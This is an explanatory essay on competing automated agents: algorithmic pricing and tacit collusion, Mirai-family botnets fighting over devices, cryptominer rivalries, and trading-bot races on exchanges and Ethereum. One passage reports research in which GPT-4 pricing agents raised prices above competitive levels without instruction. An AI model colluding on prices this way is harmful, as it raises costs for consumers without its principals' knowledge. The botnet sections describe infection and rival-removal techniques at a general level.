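A program can help keep prices high without learning anything. Profnath's rule was to charge slightly less than bordeebook, so its price rose whenever bordeebook's did. Other sellers have used this effect deliberately.

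Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion* (2022) examines the pricing programs of independent sellers on Amazon. At first, sellers who automated their prices competed harder, because most of the programs undercut their rivals. But some sellers set their programs to raise the price again at regular intervals, often at night, hoping that their rivals' programs would follow.

Suppose two sellers' programs each undercut the other by 1% and stop at $20, the lowest price either seller will accept. Starting from $30, the price reaches $20 in about 20 rounds and stays there. But if one program then jumps back to $30, the other moves to $29.70 and the decline starts again. With repeated jumps, the price averages about $25. The seller that jumps first loses sales until the other program reacts, so it makes sense to jump at night, when few people are shopping. The second seller's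 program helps keep the price up, even though that seller only wanted to be the cheapest.

US regulators accuse Amazon itself of exploiting rivals' programs in this way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states sued the company in September 2023 over several practices, including a pricing program called Project Nessie. According to the complaint, Nessie predicted for which products other online shops would follow a price increase by Amazon, raised those prices, and kept them high once the other shops had followed. The FTC alleges that Nessie brought Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit, that Amazon switched the program off when it expected more public attention, and that the company has considered using it again since pausing it in 2019.

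Amazon replied that the FTC had misdescribed Nessie. It said the program was meant to stop automatic price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that it ran for a few years on some products, did not work as intended and was scrapped. The problem Amazon describes is plausible, because two shops' programs that keep undercutting each other with no minimum price will drive prices ever lower, the reverse of the book spiral. But a program can prevent this by stopping its price matching at some point, without predicting who will follow a price increase. Internal records of what Nessie was built to maximise would therefore be better evidence than either side's description.

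In September 2024, a federal judge dismissed some of the states' claims but let the FTC's case continue, including the claim about Nessie. At that stage the judge had to assume the FTC's factual allegations were true, so the ruling does not confirm them. The court later scheduled a trial for February 2027.

If the FTC is right, Amazon intended the higher prices, and the other shops' programs helped produce them without anyone telling them to. The case is therefore hard to fit into ordinary competition law, which mostly deals with agreements between companies. The FTC instead relies on a broader ban on unfair methods of competition, under which it does not have to prove an agreement.

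### Language models as price setters

Language models may be able to keep prices high without years of practice. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They put two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a simulated market much like the one Calvano and colleagues had used. In each period, each agent received the past prices and its own results, wrote notes for later periods and set a price. The researchers told the agents to seek high long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

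Within 300 periods, the agents were charging clearly more than competitive prices. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when slightly different instructions pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Agents given the other version expressed more concern in their notes about starting a price war.

These agents did not have to discover price wars by trial and error. Hadfield and Koh observe that language models learn from economics textbooks and accounts of how people behave in markets, which often discuss the dangers of price wars. The objection that collusion takes hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn is therefore much weaker for these agents than for Q-learning.

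The objection about similar programs still applies, because both agents used the same model and each may have found it easy to anticipate the other. Calvano and colleagues raised this concern about their own experiment, in which both firms used the same type of learning program. A market where every firm uses a different model might be more competitive. But many firms buy their models from the same few developers, and in one of the trading simulations described earlier, more capable models behaved more alike. It may therefore be realistic to assume that firms in some markets will use similar programs.

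Researchers have since tested newer models in other simulated businesses, including Anthropic's pricing game and Vending-Bench Arena, where agents run competing vending machines. Agents in Vending-Bench Arena can message each other, so they can also agree on prices openly, as an ordinary cartel does. According to Clark and Ershov, existing laws already cover companies that explicitly agree to fix prices through software. Collusion without any agreement, which most countries do not prohibit, is a harder legal problem.

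Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators could demand a company's pricing program and test it in a simulation of its market. As in the researchers' own experiment, a regulator could force one firm to cut its price and see whether the program punishes the cut. This should work well for a program with a fixed table of values. For a language-model agent, the regulator would also need the exact instructions and the notes the agent had written for itself, because changing a few phrases was enough to move the price in the GPT-4 experiment.

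## Botnets fighting over home devices and servers, 2014 to 2026

Unlike the Wikipedia bots, which nobody had told to undo each other's work, the malware that spread through home routers and cameras from 2016 was programmed to remove rivals. SpyEye and TDL4 had been programmed to do the same on PCs, but now dozens of strains were competing for the same few hundred thousand devices, and researchers could count many of the takeovers.

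### How Mirai took and held a device

Mirai split the work of spreading between the infected devices and its operator's servers. An infected device contacted random internet addresses until another device answered, then tried ten username and password pairs from its built-in list. If a pair worked, the infected device sent the pair and the address to a server. A separate program called the loader then logged in and installed Mirai.

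Once installed, Mirai blocked other remote logins and removed rival malware, including an older family called Qbot, a strain called .anime and other versions of Mirai. It then searched for new devices to infect while it waited for commands.

Mirai's developers added some of these features over its first two months. In a sample collected on 29 September 2016, Antonakakis and colleagues found code that aggressively removed rivals. Mirai already held more than 200,000 devices by then, so the code probably did more to help it keep devices than to help it spread initially.

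Mirai grew quickly at first. On 1 August 2016, a single computer scanned the internet for about two hours. The botnet appeared about 40 minutes later, with 834 devices in the first minute, 11,000 within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. It levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September, then briefly peaked at 600,000 in late November, after one variant began to use a flaw in the system internet providers use to manage customers' routers.

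By the end of February 2017, about 100,000 infected devices remained. The decline was concentrated in certain networks, which suggests that some internet providers had taken action. On Telefónica Colombia's network, for example, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5%, or more than 38,000.

### Rival operators after the source code came out

By one estimate, two newer botnets overtook the original in size in mid-October 2016, within weeks of the code's release. Antonakakis and colleagues based the estimate on how often devices at a large US internet provider looked up the address of each botnet's control server.

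Frequent code changes did not guarantee success. One botnet whose operator kept adding passwords ranked only 19th of 33. The botnet with the highest peak showed no sign of development in the samples the researchers collected.

The operators also attacked each other's servers. Of 484 internet addresses that sent attack orders to Mirai devices, 47 were also targets of Mirai attacks. One address linked to a control server was the seventh most common target, with 106 attacks involving nine groups of control servers. A control server overwhelmed with traffic cannot pass on orders, so its operator temporarily loses the use of the botnet, but the devices stay infected.

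Removing rivals soon became a standard feature. By 2020, Trend Micro had found it in variants of Mirai, Qbot and Kaiten, the three main code families for this kind of malware. A strain called Momentum carried a list of 438 program names to stop, compared with about 20 malicious programs on TDL4's list nine years earlier. Criminals could rent a Qbot botnet from $5, and some sellers offered a complete package, including a "bot killer", for more than $150. A beginner could therefore run malware that removed its rivals without writing the code to do it.

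### What 7,500 decoys recorded

The most detailed measurements of this contest come from a 2020 study by Harm Griffioen and Christian Doerr, which is also a chapter of Griffioen's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Cyber Threat Intelligence*. In early 2018, they ran 7,500 honeypots for six weeks in home, business and cloud networks. The honeypots recorded 300 million login attempts from 203,920 internet addresses. Griffioen and Doerr also monitored about 65,000 unused addresses for Mirai's search traffic.

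Most strains could be identified by the command they sent to test whether a login had worked. In Mirai, this command contained the strain's name, and people who copied the code usually changed the name. The researchers counted 39 strains. The largest, Miori, appeared on 75,249 devices, compared with 62,235 for strains that still used the name Mirai.

A flaw in Mirai also let the researchers work out when each infection began. Mirai chose its targets with a random-number generator whose starting value depended largely on the time. The researchers could try every plausible starting value until one reproduced a device's traffic, which gave them the time of infection, so they could follow a single device as it passed from one strain to another.

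In 88.5% of new infections, some strain had infected the device before. On an average day, 27,182 devices became infected and 26,757 lost their infection, so a strain could grow quickly only by gaining devices that other strains had held.

About 28,000 devices changed strain at least once, while about 175,000 had only one strain throughout. Most of those that changed did so after a restart had wiped the malware. A device typically went 33 hours before its next infection, but only 1.5 hours if the same strain came back. Mirai's operators kept a list of passwords that had worked, which made it easy to reinfect devices. They may also have watched for devices that stopped reporting in, although Griffioen and Doerr could not prove this from outside the botnet.

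This contest was therefore partly a race, in which the first strain to log in after a restart usually kept the device until the next one. Large botnets had an advantage because they had more devices searching. The correlation between a botnet's size and the time it needed to take over a device was about −0.5, so size explains roughly a quarter of the variation in that time.

More than one strain could also infect the same running device because of a mistake in Mirai's code. Some devices accept remote logins through a second, less common channel, which Mirai searched but did not close. As a result, 8.9% of infected devices held more than one strain at some point. Miori shared 5,680 devices with rivals, but the researchers never found a rival running alongside Masuta or Sora, whose developers had apparently corrected the mistake.

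### Local niches and copied passwords

A small strain could still grow quickly by finding devices that others had missed. Masuta's author added the default password of an old video recorder, and in one day the strain grew from 810 to 3,455 devices in Vietnam. Another strain, Akuma, had 17 username and password pairs that no other strain used, including one for a mobile router popular in Japan. Most of the devices Akuma infected were in Japan.

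Strains also differed in how long they lasted on a given network. On one network, devices infected with Masuta restarted after 32 minutes on average and those infected with Miori after 106 minutes, while infections by the Hajime botnet lasted nine times as long as the network's average. The devices restarted at different times, so a power cut or a coordinated clean-up cannot explain the difference. More likely, some strains crashed the type of device common on that network, which opened it to rival strains again.

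Malware authors copied passwords from each other, mostly from strains at least as large as their own. Miori contained only a few copied passwords, all from Mirai, while smaller strains relied heavily on passwords that others had found. A new password therefore gave a temporary advantage. As in the contest between Netsky and MyDoom, people, not the programs, made these changes.

The number of strains overstates the number of rivals. Akuma and another strain, XWIFZ, shared many of their loading servers, so the same people may have run both. During the study, one loading server changed the name it used. Some strains also avoided certain business networks, perhaps to avoid honeypots. The study's honeypots probably still missed few devices, because a large network operator's records for one day contained only 2.9% more attacking addresses than the researchers had seen.

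### Could a botnet survive without its operator?

Griffioen and Doerr calculated that each infection led to an average of 1.0033 new ones. At that rate, the number of infected devices takes about 210 generations of infection to double. A small drop, to 0.99, would instead halve the number in about 69 generations. That is about five weeks if a generation lasts 12 hours, the average time that a router stayed infected.

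The researchers concluded that Mirai and its variants would die out if their operators stopped reseeding them. A figure of 1.0033 is just high enough for survival, but it includes infections that the operators' servers produced. New infections also came in sudden bursts, whereas thousands of devices searching at random should have produced a steady flow. In most strains, an infected device could find a victim but needed the loader to infect it, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the design.

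Another botnet, Mozi, has survived without its operators. It appeared in 2019 and spread through weak passwords and known flaws in routers and video recorders. In late 2023, somebody sent out an update that shut Mozi down and replaced it with another program. It is unclear whether Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities sent the update. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, 2026) still found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day during ten months of measurements. Earlier studies had found 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022.

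Mozi differs from Mirai mainly in that every infected device stores a copy of the malware and can pass it on. The researchers saw 165,989 addresses offering Mozi for download, but only seven for a comparison botnet with an active operator. Blocking those seven servers could stop the comparison botnet from spreading, but Mozi has no similarly small set of servers to block.

Mozi's devices also find each other without a central server. Each one keeps a list of up to 128 others and drops those that stop responding. The typical infection lasts only about ten hours, but a few longer-lasting ones help keep the network connected. In measurements of these lists, 83 devices stayed active throughout, and 71% of all the others had listed at least one of them.

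A continuing supply of vulnerable devices matters as much as the botnet's design. Mozi's population has stayed roughly level. It should have shrunk as people replaced or updated their devices, because the newest flaw it uses dates from 2022. In September 2025, infections rose sharply in Pakistan, where one internet provider went from 4 infected addresses to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that someone had connected a batch of old devices.

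However, Mozi can no longer adapt. The same five versions circulated throughout the study, and many devices still had instructions to report to a website that no longer responds. If a rival's author found a way to remove Mozi, nobody would update it in response unless the original operators returned, which the researchers think is still possible.

### Taking or destroying devices to deny them to others

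Some people took over devices apparently to keep criminals out. The security company Symantec described an early example, Wifatch, in October 2015, about a year after a researcher had noticed it on his own router. Wifatch got in through weak passwords, switched off remote logins and left a message telling the owner to change the password and update the software. It also removed some known malware. Symantec estimated that Wifatch was on tens of thousands of devices, and it had seen no attacks from them.

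Like Welchia in 2003, Wifatch entered devices without their owners' permission and left back doors. But it accepted only commands with its developers' digital signature, which made it harder for anyone else to misuse. The developers later published most of its source code and said they wanted to make the devices safer.

Hajime, which appeared in 2016, also blocked several common ways into a device as soon as it arrived. *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, by Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, reports about 40,000 active infected devices at a time in early 2018. On 24 March, Hajime's operator added a way to break into MikroTik routers, and within about a day and a half the count passed 93,000. After another addition in May, the count peaked at 95,746.

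As with Welchia, Hajime's blocking of other malware is weak evidence that its author meant well. Some people thought the author had good intentions because Hajime had launched no attacks by the time of the study, but someone collecting devices for later use could also have held off. Its operator issued 50 updates in about ten weeks in 2018, which is a lot of work for a botnet with no visible purpose.

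Hajime's protection also tended to be brief. Infections typically lasted about five hours, and restarts probably ended many of them. Herwig and colleagues report that the operator added a way for Hajime to survive restarts in March 2018. It is hard to tell how far Hajime held Mirai back, because internet providers were cleaning up devices over the same period.

BrickerBot's author designed it to destroy vulnerable devices. It erased or corrupted their storage and cut their internet connections, which often left them unusable. The security company Radware described the malware in April 2017, after one of the company's honeypots recorded 1,895 attempted attacks in four days. The author, who used the name Janit0r, called the project "Internet Chemotherapy". When he announced its end that December, he claimed to have disabled more than 10 million devices.

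Nobody has confirmed that figure, and a disabled device can no longer be counted over the internet. Even if it is accurate, BrickerBot did not end the contest. Griffioen and Doerr found about 200,000 devices infected with Mirai or its variants a few weeks later. Destroying a device keeps it from every botnet, but its owner bears the loss and may buy a replacement that is just as insecure.

### Why miners have more to gain from eviction

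Criminals also fight over hijacked company servers, which they use to mine cryptocurrency while the owners pay for the equipment and electricity. A mining program earns money by doing huge numbers of calculations, so its income depends on how much processor time it gets.

In 2019, the security company Intezer described a contest between two such groups, Pacha and Rocke, on rented cloud servers. Pacha's malware searched for Rocke's miner and removed it. It also changed the server's network settings so that Rocke's software could not reach the addresses it needed, much as TDL4 had cut off rival botnets on PCs.

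Two other groups, Kinsing and TeamTNT, competed for servers whose owners had left the controls of Docker, a program for running applications, open to the internet. Both groups' installation scripts removed competing miners, and TeamTNT's list of miners to remove included Kinsing. In 2020, the security company Cado found that TeamTNT had also copied some of Kinsing's code.

In November 2025, Oligo Security reported a campaign against clusters of computers used for AI work. The attackers broke in through Ray, a program that divides large AI jobs among many machines, and used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency and spread further. Their malware stopped rival mining programs and blocked those programs' connections. It also limited its own processor use to about 60% so that owners would be less likely to notice. The attackers apparently used AI to write parts of the code, but in Oligo's account,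 the malware removed rivals by following fixed scripts, not because an AI agent decided to.

Sharing a machine hurts a miner much more than it hurts a botnet that floods websites with traffic. If two miners split a server's processor equally, each earns half as much as it would alone. Now suppose that two botnets share a router, and that each attacks for one hour a day at a random time, using all the bandwidth it can get. On average, their attacks overlap for 1/24 of each botnet's attack time, and each loses half of the bandwidth during the overlap. Each botnet therefore loses 1/48 of its traffic, or about 2%.

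| Rivals on the machine | Miner's share of processor time | Botnet's share of bandwidth during its attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 97.9% |
| 3 | 25% | 93.9% |

Removing one rival doubles the miner's income but raises the botnet's traffic by only about 2%. Searching for victims adds little to the load. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated that most Mirai devices sent less than 250 bytes, roughly a short paragraph of text, per second while they searched.

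A busy miner is also easier to find than a botnet waiting for orders. A script can look for and stop any unfamiliar program that uses a large share of the processor. A waiting botnet uses very little, so a rival usually has to recognise it by name or other traces.

Botnets that only send traffic also remove rivals, partly in self-defence. A botnet loses about 2% by sharing with a peaceful rival in this example, but a hostile one could take the whole device, so it is safer to remove any rival and close the way in. Another reason is that the removal routine is easy to copy, as it was for malware on PCs. Trend Micro adds that security products often block the addresses of infected routers, so a careless rival can also hurt an operator who sells access to the router's connection, much as in advertising fraud.

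Criminal groups can share infected devices when one party controls access. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reports Google's finding that a Chinese manufacturer shipped TV boxes with malware already installed. The manufacturer sold access to criminal groups and loaded their programs onto the boxes. Several proxy services, which hide customers' traffic behind other people's internet addresses, could then sell the same connections. The groups had less reason to fight because the manufacturer decided who got in, and it earned more by admitting several.

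### Aisuru and the devices that others lost

Police usually shut down a botnet by seizing its control servers or arresting its operator. The infected devices then stop receiving commands, but they are often as vulnerable as before. In August 2025, US authorities charged a 22-year-old from Oregon with running a botnet called Rapper Bot, according to Krebs on Security. The following month, Cryptopolitan's *FBI takes down major botnet but accidentally frees 95,000 devices* (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that other criminals had rushed to take over the nearly 95,000 devices freed by an FBI takedown, probably that of Rapper Bot. A rival botnet called Aisuru had captured more than a quarter of them.

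That is at least 24,000 devices. Aisuru was already growing fast. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* cites an estimate by the research group Black Lotus Labs that the number of devices active in Aisuru each day rose from about 50,000 to 200,000 within weeks in 2025. If the two reports cover the same period, the freed devices account for roughly a sixth of that increase. The takedown helped Aisuru, but Aisuru would have become very large anyway. In October 2025, it launched a brief attack of nearly 30 trillion bits per second, a record at the time and almost 50 times as large as Mirai's 2016 attack on the journalist Brian Krebs's website.

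Aisuru's operators also used it to start a second botnet, Kimwolf, which could reach devices behind a home router that were not directly open to the internet. Older botnets had missed a large group of these devices. After the security company Synthient published the method on 2 January 2026, several other botnets copied it and began to compete for the same devices, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Publishing the method helped owners and internet providers slow Kimwolf down, but it may also have helped Kimwolf's rivals.

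In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Germany and Canada acted at almost the same time against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. Together the four had infected more than three million devices. Disrupting several rivals at once makes it harder for one to take over another's devices. But researchers were already describing a new Mirai variant that was competing for vulnerable devices, according to FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues*.

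Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* describes how the operators scrambled to rebuild Aisuru, which later used records on the Ethereum blockchain to direct infected devices to their control servers. Police cannot seize these records as they can an ordinary internet domain. An expert quoted by SC Media warned that operators could target the same devices again because the takedown had not made the devices more secure.

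There is no public count of how many of the three million devices joined other botnets after March 2026. The 2018 measurements suggest it could have happened quickly, since a device that lost its infection was typically infected again within a day or two. The clean-up in Colombia had a more lasting effect on Mirai, probably because the internet provider made the devices harder to infect or reach. Criminals continue to reuse Mirai's code. In *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (August 2026), Poireault reported on another botnet built from it, almost ten years after Mirai's author published the code.

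## Races between trading bots for the same profit, 2015 to 2026

In a race between trading bots on the London Stock Exchange, the winner typically beats the runner-up by less than 50 millionths of a second. By contrast, when a restart wiped Mirai from a router, the next strain of malware often had hours to infect it before a rival did. Losing a trading race does not harm the loser's machine, but trading firms spend heavily to win, and the races also cost money for investors who take no part in them.

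### How a price change starts a race

A race begins when a price changes in one market and an offer in another market still reflects the old price. Suppose a firm in New York offers 1,000 shares of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, at $200.00. In Chicago, the price of the E-mini, a futures contract on the same index, rises, and SPY is now worth $200.05. The firm's program tries to cancel its offer, while the programs of nine other firms try to buy at the old price. If one of them succeeds, it gains $50 at the first firm's expense.

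The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If all ten firms are equally fast, the first firm cancels in time in only one race out of ten, so it loses $45 per race on average. To cover such losses, it charges slightly more when it sells and pays slightly less when it buys, so ordinary investors bear the cost whenever they trade with it.

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame the exchange's rules for the race. Because the exchange takes one message at a time, one firm profits from a price change that all the firms see at practically the same moment. That firm doesn't need the usual advantages of learning the news before others or understanding it better.

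The three economists found that competition, which would normally shrink such a profit, only shortened the race. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, the median opportunity between the E-mini and SPY lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, but opportunities remained just as profitable. Faster programs shorten the time an offer stays out of date, but they don't affect how far the price has moved. In the example, the old offer is five cents too cheap whether the fastest program arrives after 97 thousandths of a second or after 7.

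A firm that becomes faster wins more races until its rivals catch up. By then, they have all paid for new equipment, and their chances of winning are the same as before. *Do High Frequency Traders Need to be Regulated* mentions a $300 million fibre-optic cable that Spread Networks built from Chicago to the New York area. By comparison, Budish and his co-authors estimated that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY was worth about $75 million a year to all firms combined.

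### How rivals can spend the whole prize

A firm that builds a fast connection cannot get its money back if a rival's connection is faster. Economists use the term "all-pay auction" for a contest in which the losers also pay.

Suppose two equal firms compete for a prize worth 100. Each secretly decides how much to spend, and the one that spends more wins. A firm cannot settle on a fixed amount, because if it always spent 60, its rival would spend 61. The only stable solution is for each firm to choose at random between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. A firm that spends b then beats its rival with probability b/100, so its average winnings are:

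100 × b/100 = b

This equals what it spent, so it breaks even on average whatever amount it chooses. On average, each firm spends 50 and together they spend 100, the whole value of the prize.

With n equal rivals, each still breaks even and spends 100/n on average. Adding rivals therefore leaves average total spending at 100, but the losers together pay a larger share of it.

| Equal rivals | Average spending per rival | Winner's average spending | Losers' combined average spending |
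|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 60 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 52.6 | 47.4 |

Rivals spend the full value of the prize, on average, only if they are evenly matched. If two firms compete for a prize of 100 and one has to pay twice as much as the other for the same speed, they spend an average of only 50 between them. The weaker firm has little reason to spend much, so the stronger one can win cheaply. The stronger firm wins three races out of four and makes an average profit of 50, while the weaker one breaks even.

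### What the London Stock Exchange's records show

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races using the exchange's message record, which includes failed attempts. Britain's financial regulator obtained the data, which contain about 2.2 billion messages from nine weeks in 2015 and cover the 350 largest listed companies.

The researchers counted an event as a race if at least two participants went for the same offer at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The second message also had to arrive too soon to be a reaction to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 millionths of a second to process a message, and even the fastest firms needed another 29 millionths to respond to the result.

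Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The average race lasted 79 millionths of a second, so each company's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day. About 22% of trading in these shares took place during races. In about 4% of races, messages arrived so close together that the first to reach the exchange lost because the exchange happened to process a later one faster.

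Six firms won 82% of the races and also accounted for more than 80% of the losses. They seem to have been closely matched with each other and well ahead of everyone else, which makes it hard to tell how much of the prize they spent trying to win it. In the simple model, six equal firms would spend all of it, but a firm with a lasting advantage would keep some profit. The message data cover the firms' winnings from each trade but not their spending on cables and engineers.

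About 90% of races ended with somebody trading against the old offer, and the other 10% ended with its owner cancelling in time. Often the owner did not come close to cancelling in time. The average race had about three attempts to trade and 0.4 attempts to cancel. Firms outside the top six had made more than half of the offers that racing programs took.

The average race was worth only about £2, but races added up to about £60 million a year in Britain. The researchers estimated the worldwide total for shares at about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race was defined. The worldwide estimate is much less certain because it extends a pattern from nine weeks of trading in London to other countries.

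The races worked like a tax on investors of about 0.005%, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Ending them would reduce the cost of trading by an estimated 17%. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that households saving for retirement need not worry about this cost, but that it matters to large investors. Budish had proposed a remedy for the races before he helped to measure them, so he had a stake in the result. But the study's finding that each investor loses very little also gives some support to defenders of fast trading.

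### Buying first place on a blockchain

Firms trading on a stock exchange pay for speed in advance, through cables and equipment, while bots on a blockchain can pay to go first in each race.

To trade on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, a user sends a transaction to a network of computers. The transaction is publicly visible while it waits to be added to a block, a batch of transactions that the network processes together. In 2019, a new block appeared about every 15 seconds, and the operators who assembled blocks were called miners. Ethereum measures computation in units called gas, and users offer a price per unit for each transaction. Miners earned these fees, so they usually put the transactions with the highest gas price first. A bot could therefore read a waiting transaction, work out its effect, and offer a higher gas price to have its own transaction processed first.

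This is especially useful on a decentralised exchange, where a program on the blockchain trades with anyone at a price it calculates from its own reserves. A common rule is to keep the product of its two reserves constant. Suppose the program charges no fee and holds 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 100,000 units of a token. If a user sends 10 ether to buy tokens, the program will hold 110 ether, so it keeps 10,000,000/110, or about 90,909 tokens, and gives the user the other 9,091.

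Now suppose a bot sees this order waiting and buys first, also with 10 ether. The bot gets the 9,091 tokens, and the user gets only 7,576 because the bot's purchase has raised the price. The bot then sells its tokens for 11.8 ether, a profit of 1.8 ether at the user's expense. Traders call this a sandwich, since the bot trades immediately before and after its victim.

### Bidding wars between bots

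Several bots may see the same opportunity and bid against each other for it. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) recorded these auctions. In one case from November 2018, somebody had apparently mistyped an order and offered to buy an obscure token at ten times its market price. A bot could gain about $267 by buying the token from another trader and selling it to this person.

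Two bots bid against each other for the trade for about 13 seconds. One made 42 bids and the other 43, and the gas price they offered rose from about 25 to more than 8,800 billionths of an ether. But the block that settled the auction included the bids they had made about five seconds in. The winner paid a fee of $5.13. The loser's transaction also entered the block, but it failed and cost its operator about $1.50. If the final bids had counted, the winner would have paid more than the trade was worth.

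The next block could come at any moment, so each bot tried to stay ahead at all times without offering more than necessary. Daian and colleagues showed that a bot that raises its bid on a fixed schedule can beat one that waits to see its rival's bids, if those bids take too long to arrive.

These auctions resemble the all-pay contest, except that the loser pays only part of its bid, because a failed transaction uses less computation. In a sample of nearly 139,000 trades, the winner typically kept 65% of the revenue. Many of these trades had only one bidder, but winners kept most of the revenue on average even in contested auctions.

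Daian and colleagues suggest that the bots had begun to cooperate without any agreement. Over time, most came to raise their bids by either 12.5%, the smallest increase that the most common Ethereum software passed on, or 15%. Small raises keep the price low for the winning bot. In the researchers' model, two bots can keep their raises small if each threatens to bid until no profit is left when the other raises too much or too soon. Pricing programs learned similar punishments in Calvano and colleagues' experiment.

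But the evidence for cooperation is weaker here. A bot designed only to outbid its rival as cheaply as possible would also choose the smallest raise. The bots were bidding faster and more often over the same period, which looks more like competition. Calvano and colleagues could test for punishment by forcing a price cut, but nobody could run such a test on other people's bots.

### Copying bots and traps

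A bot can copy other people's profitable transactions instead of finding its own opportunities. Since waiting transactions are public, it can privately simulate someone else's transaction with its own address in place of the sender's. If the simulation makes money, the bot can send the copy with a higher fee, without analyzing why the original was profitable.

Bot operators can copy ideas almost as easily as transactions. In August 2017, some of the *Flash Boys 2.0* researchers published an early report on these opportunities. They also ran a bot, which won 58% of the trades it tried until other people's bots overtook it. Most of the profitable bots in their later data had appeared shortly after that report, much as rival botnets adopted Kimwolf's method after Synthient described it.

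A bot that will copy or exploit anything profitable is also easy to deceive. A token is a program, so its author can make it handle other people's trades differently from their own. In 2021, a programmer published a token called Salmonella that gave anyone except its owner only a tenth of the amount they had bought, while reporting a complete trade. The owner could place a large order for it as bait. A sandwich bot that relied on the report would buy ahead of that order and then have only a tenth of its purchase to sell. A bot that simulated the trade and checked its own balance could have avoided the loss.

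In April 2023, operators of trading bots lost about $25 million to a more elaborate trap. By then, Ethereum had replaced miners with validators, who deposit money for the right to add blocks. Most validators used software called MEV-Boost to get finished blocks from specialist builders. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order.) An intermediary called a relay was supposed to hide a block's contents until the validator had committed to it, so the validator could not steal the trades inside.

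US prosecutors accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of getting around this protection. The brothers allegedly ran validators and used bait orders to make sandwich bots buy rarely traded tokens. A flaw in the software let the brothers see the block's contents early. They replaced their bait orders with sales of the same tokens, which left the bots holding nearly worthless tokens.

A jury could not agree on a verdict in 2025. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. The fraud charges required a false statement that mattered to the outcome, and she ruled that prosecutors had not shown one. The brothers had sent the relay false data, but *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that these data did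 not affect how the relay behaved.

Clarke said she was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was right or moral, or whether it broke laws they had not been charged under. She also noted that the trades did not take place on a regulated market with rules against such conduct. The operators had programmed their bots to exploit other people's orders, and the bots' predictable response to an apparently profitable order made the trap possible.

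### Batch auctions and sealed bids

Budish and two colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then carry out all the trades at a single price where supply meets demand. Traders who see the same news at the same time "are forced to compete on price instead of speed," the economists wrote in a passage quoted by Chicago Booth, Budish's business school.

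In the SPY example, all nine firms' orders would probably arrive in the same batch as the outdated offer at $200.00, so being first would no longer help. To get the shares, a firm would have to bid more than the others. This would push the price up to about $200.05, and the seller would receive the difference. The seller would also usually have time to cancel the offer.

A faster firm would still have an advantage if the news came just before a batch closed. But if the firm is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than its rivals and batches last a tenth of a second, this would happen for only about one news item in a thousand, so a new cable would rarely be worth its price.

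Many exchanges already open trading each day with an auction, so the method is familiar, but the way they make money may discourage them from using it all day. According to a summary of a talk by Budish on the website of the investment firm a16z crypto, modern exchanges make their money from selling data and speed, not from trading fees. If a rule change made speed nearly useless, trading firms would pay less for it.

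Ethereum took a different approach, with sealed bids. Bots now mostly send bids privately to the builders, who include the winner and leave out most of the losers. Daian and colleagues had predicted in 2019 that such bidding would become normal once validators replaced miners, because blocks would then come at regular intervals and bots would know in advance who would produce them. They also worked out that the winner would keep little profit. If two bots know that a trade is worth 100 and only the winner pays, each will bid almost 100.

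With sealed bidding, the bots' profit disappears, as it does in an all-pay contest between equals, but much less is wasted because the money goes to builders and validators instead of paying for failed attempts. The victim of a sandwich attack still gets fewer tokens. Sealed bidding mainly determines who gets the prize, while batch auctions are meant to remove it.

### Blocks full of failed attempts

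By 2025, much of the contest had moved to networks where bots could neither see waiting transactions nor bid for a particular place in the order. Base, a network started by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, is one of several that process transactions cheaply and record the results on Ethereum. These networks hide waiting transactions to protect users from sandwiches. Many bots respond by sending transactions blindly. Each transaction checks prices on various exchanges when it runs, trades if it finds a profit and otherwise stops. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* describes this strategy as accepting a high failure rate in return for small gains.

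In June 2025, Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* described a bot on Base that sent about 350 failed attempts for each successful trade. One successful trade made 12 cents. That trade and the failed attempts used about 132 million units of gas, roughly 650 times what a simple arbitrage trade needs. On several networks, such bots used more than half of the gas but paid less than a tenth of the fees. Base had increased its capacity by 11 million units of gas per second between November 2024 and February 2025, and the bots used almost all of the increase.

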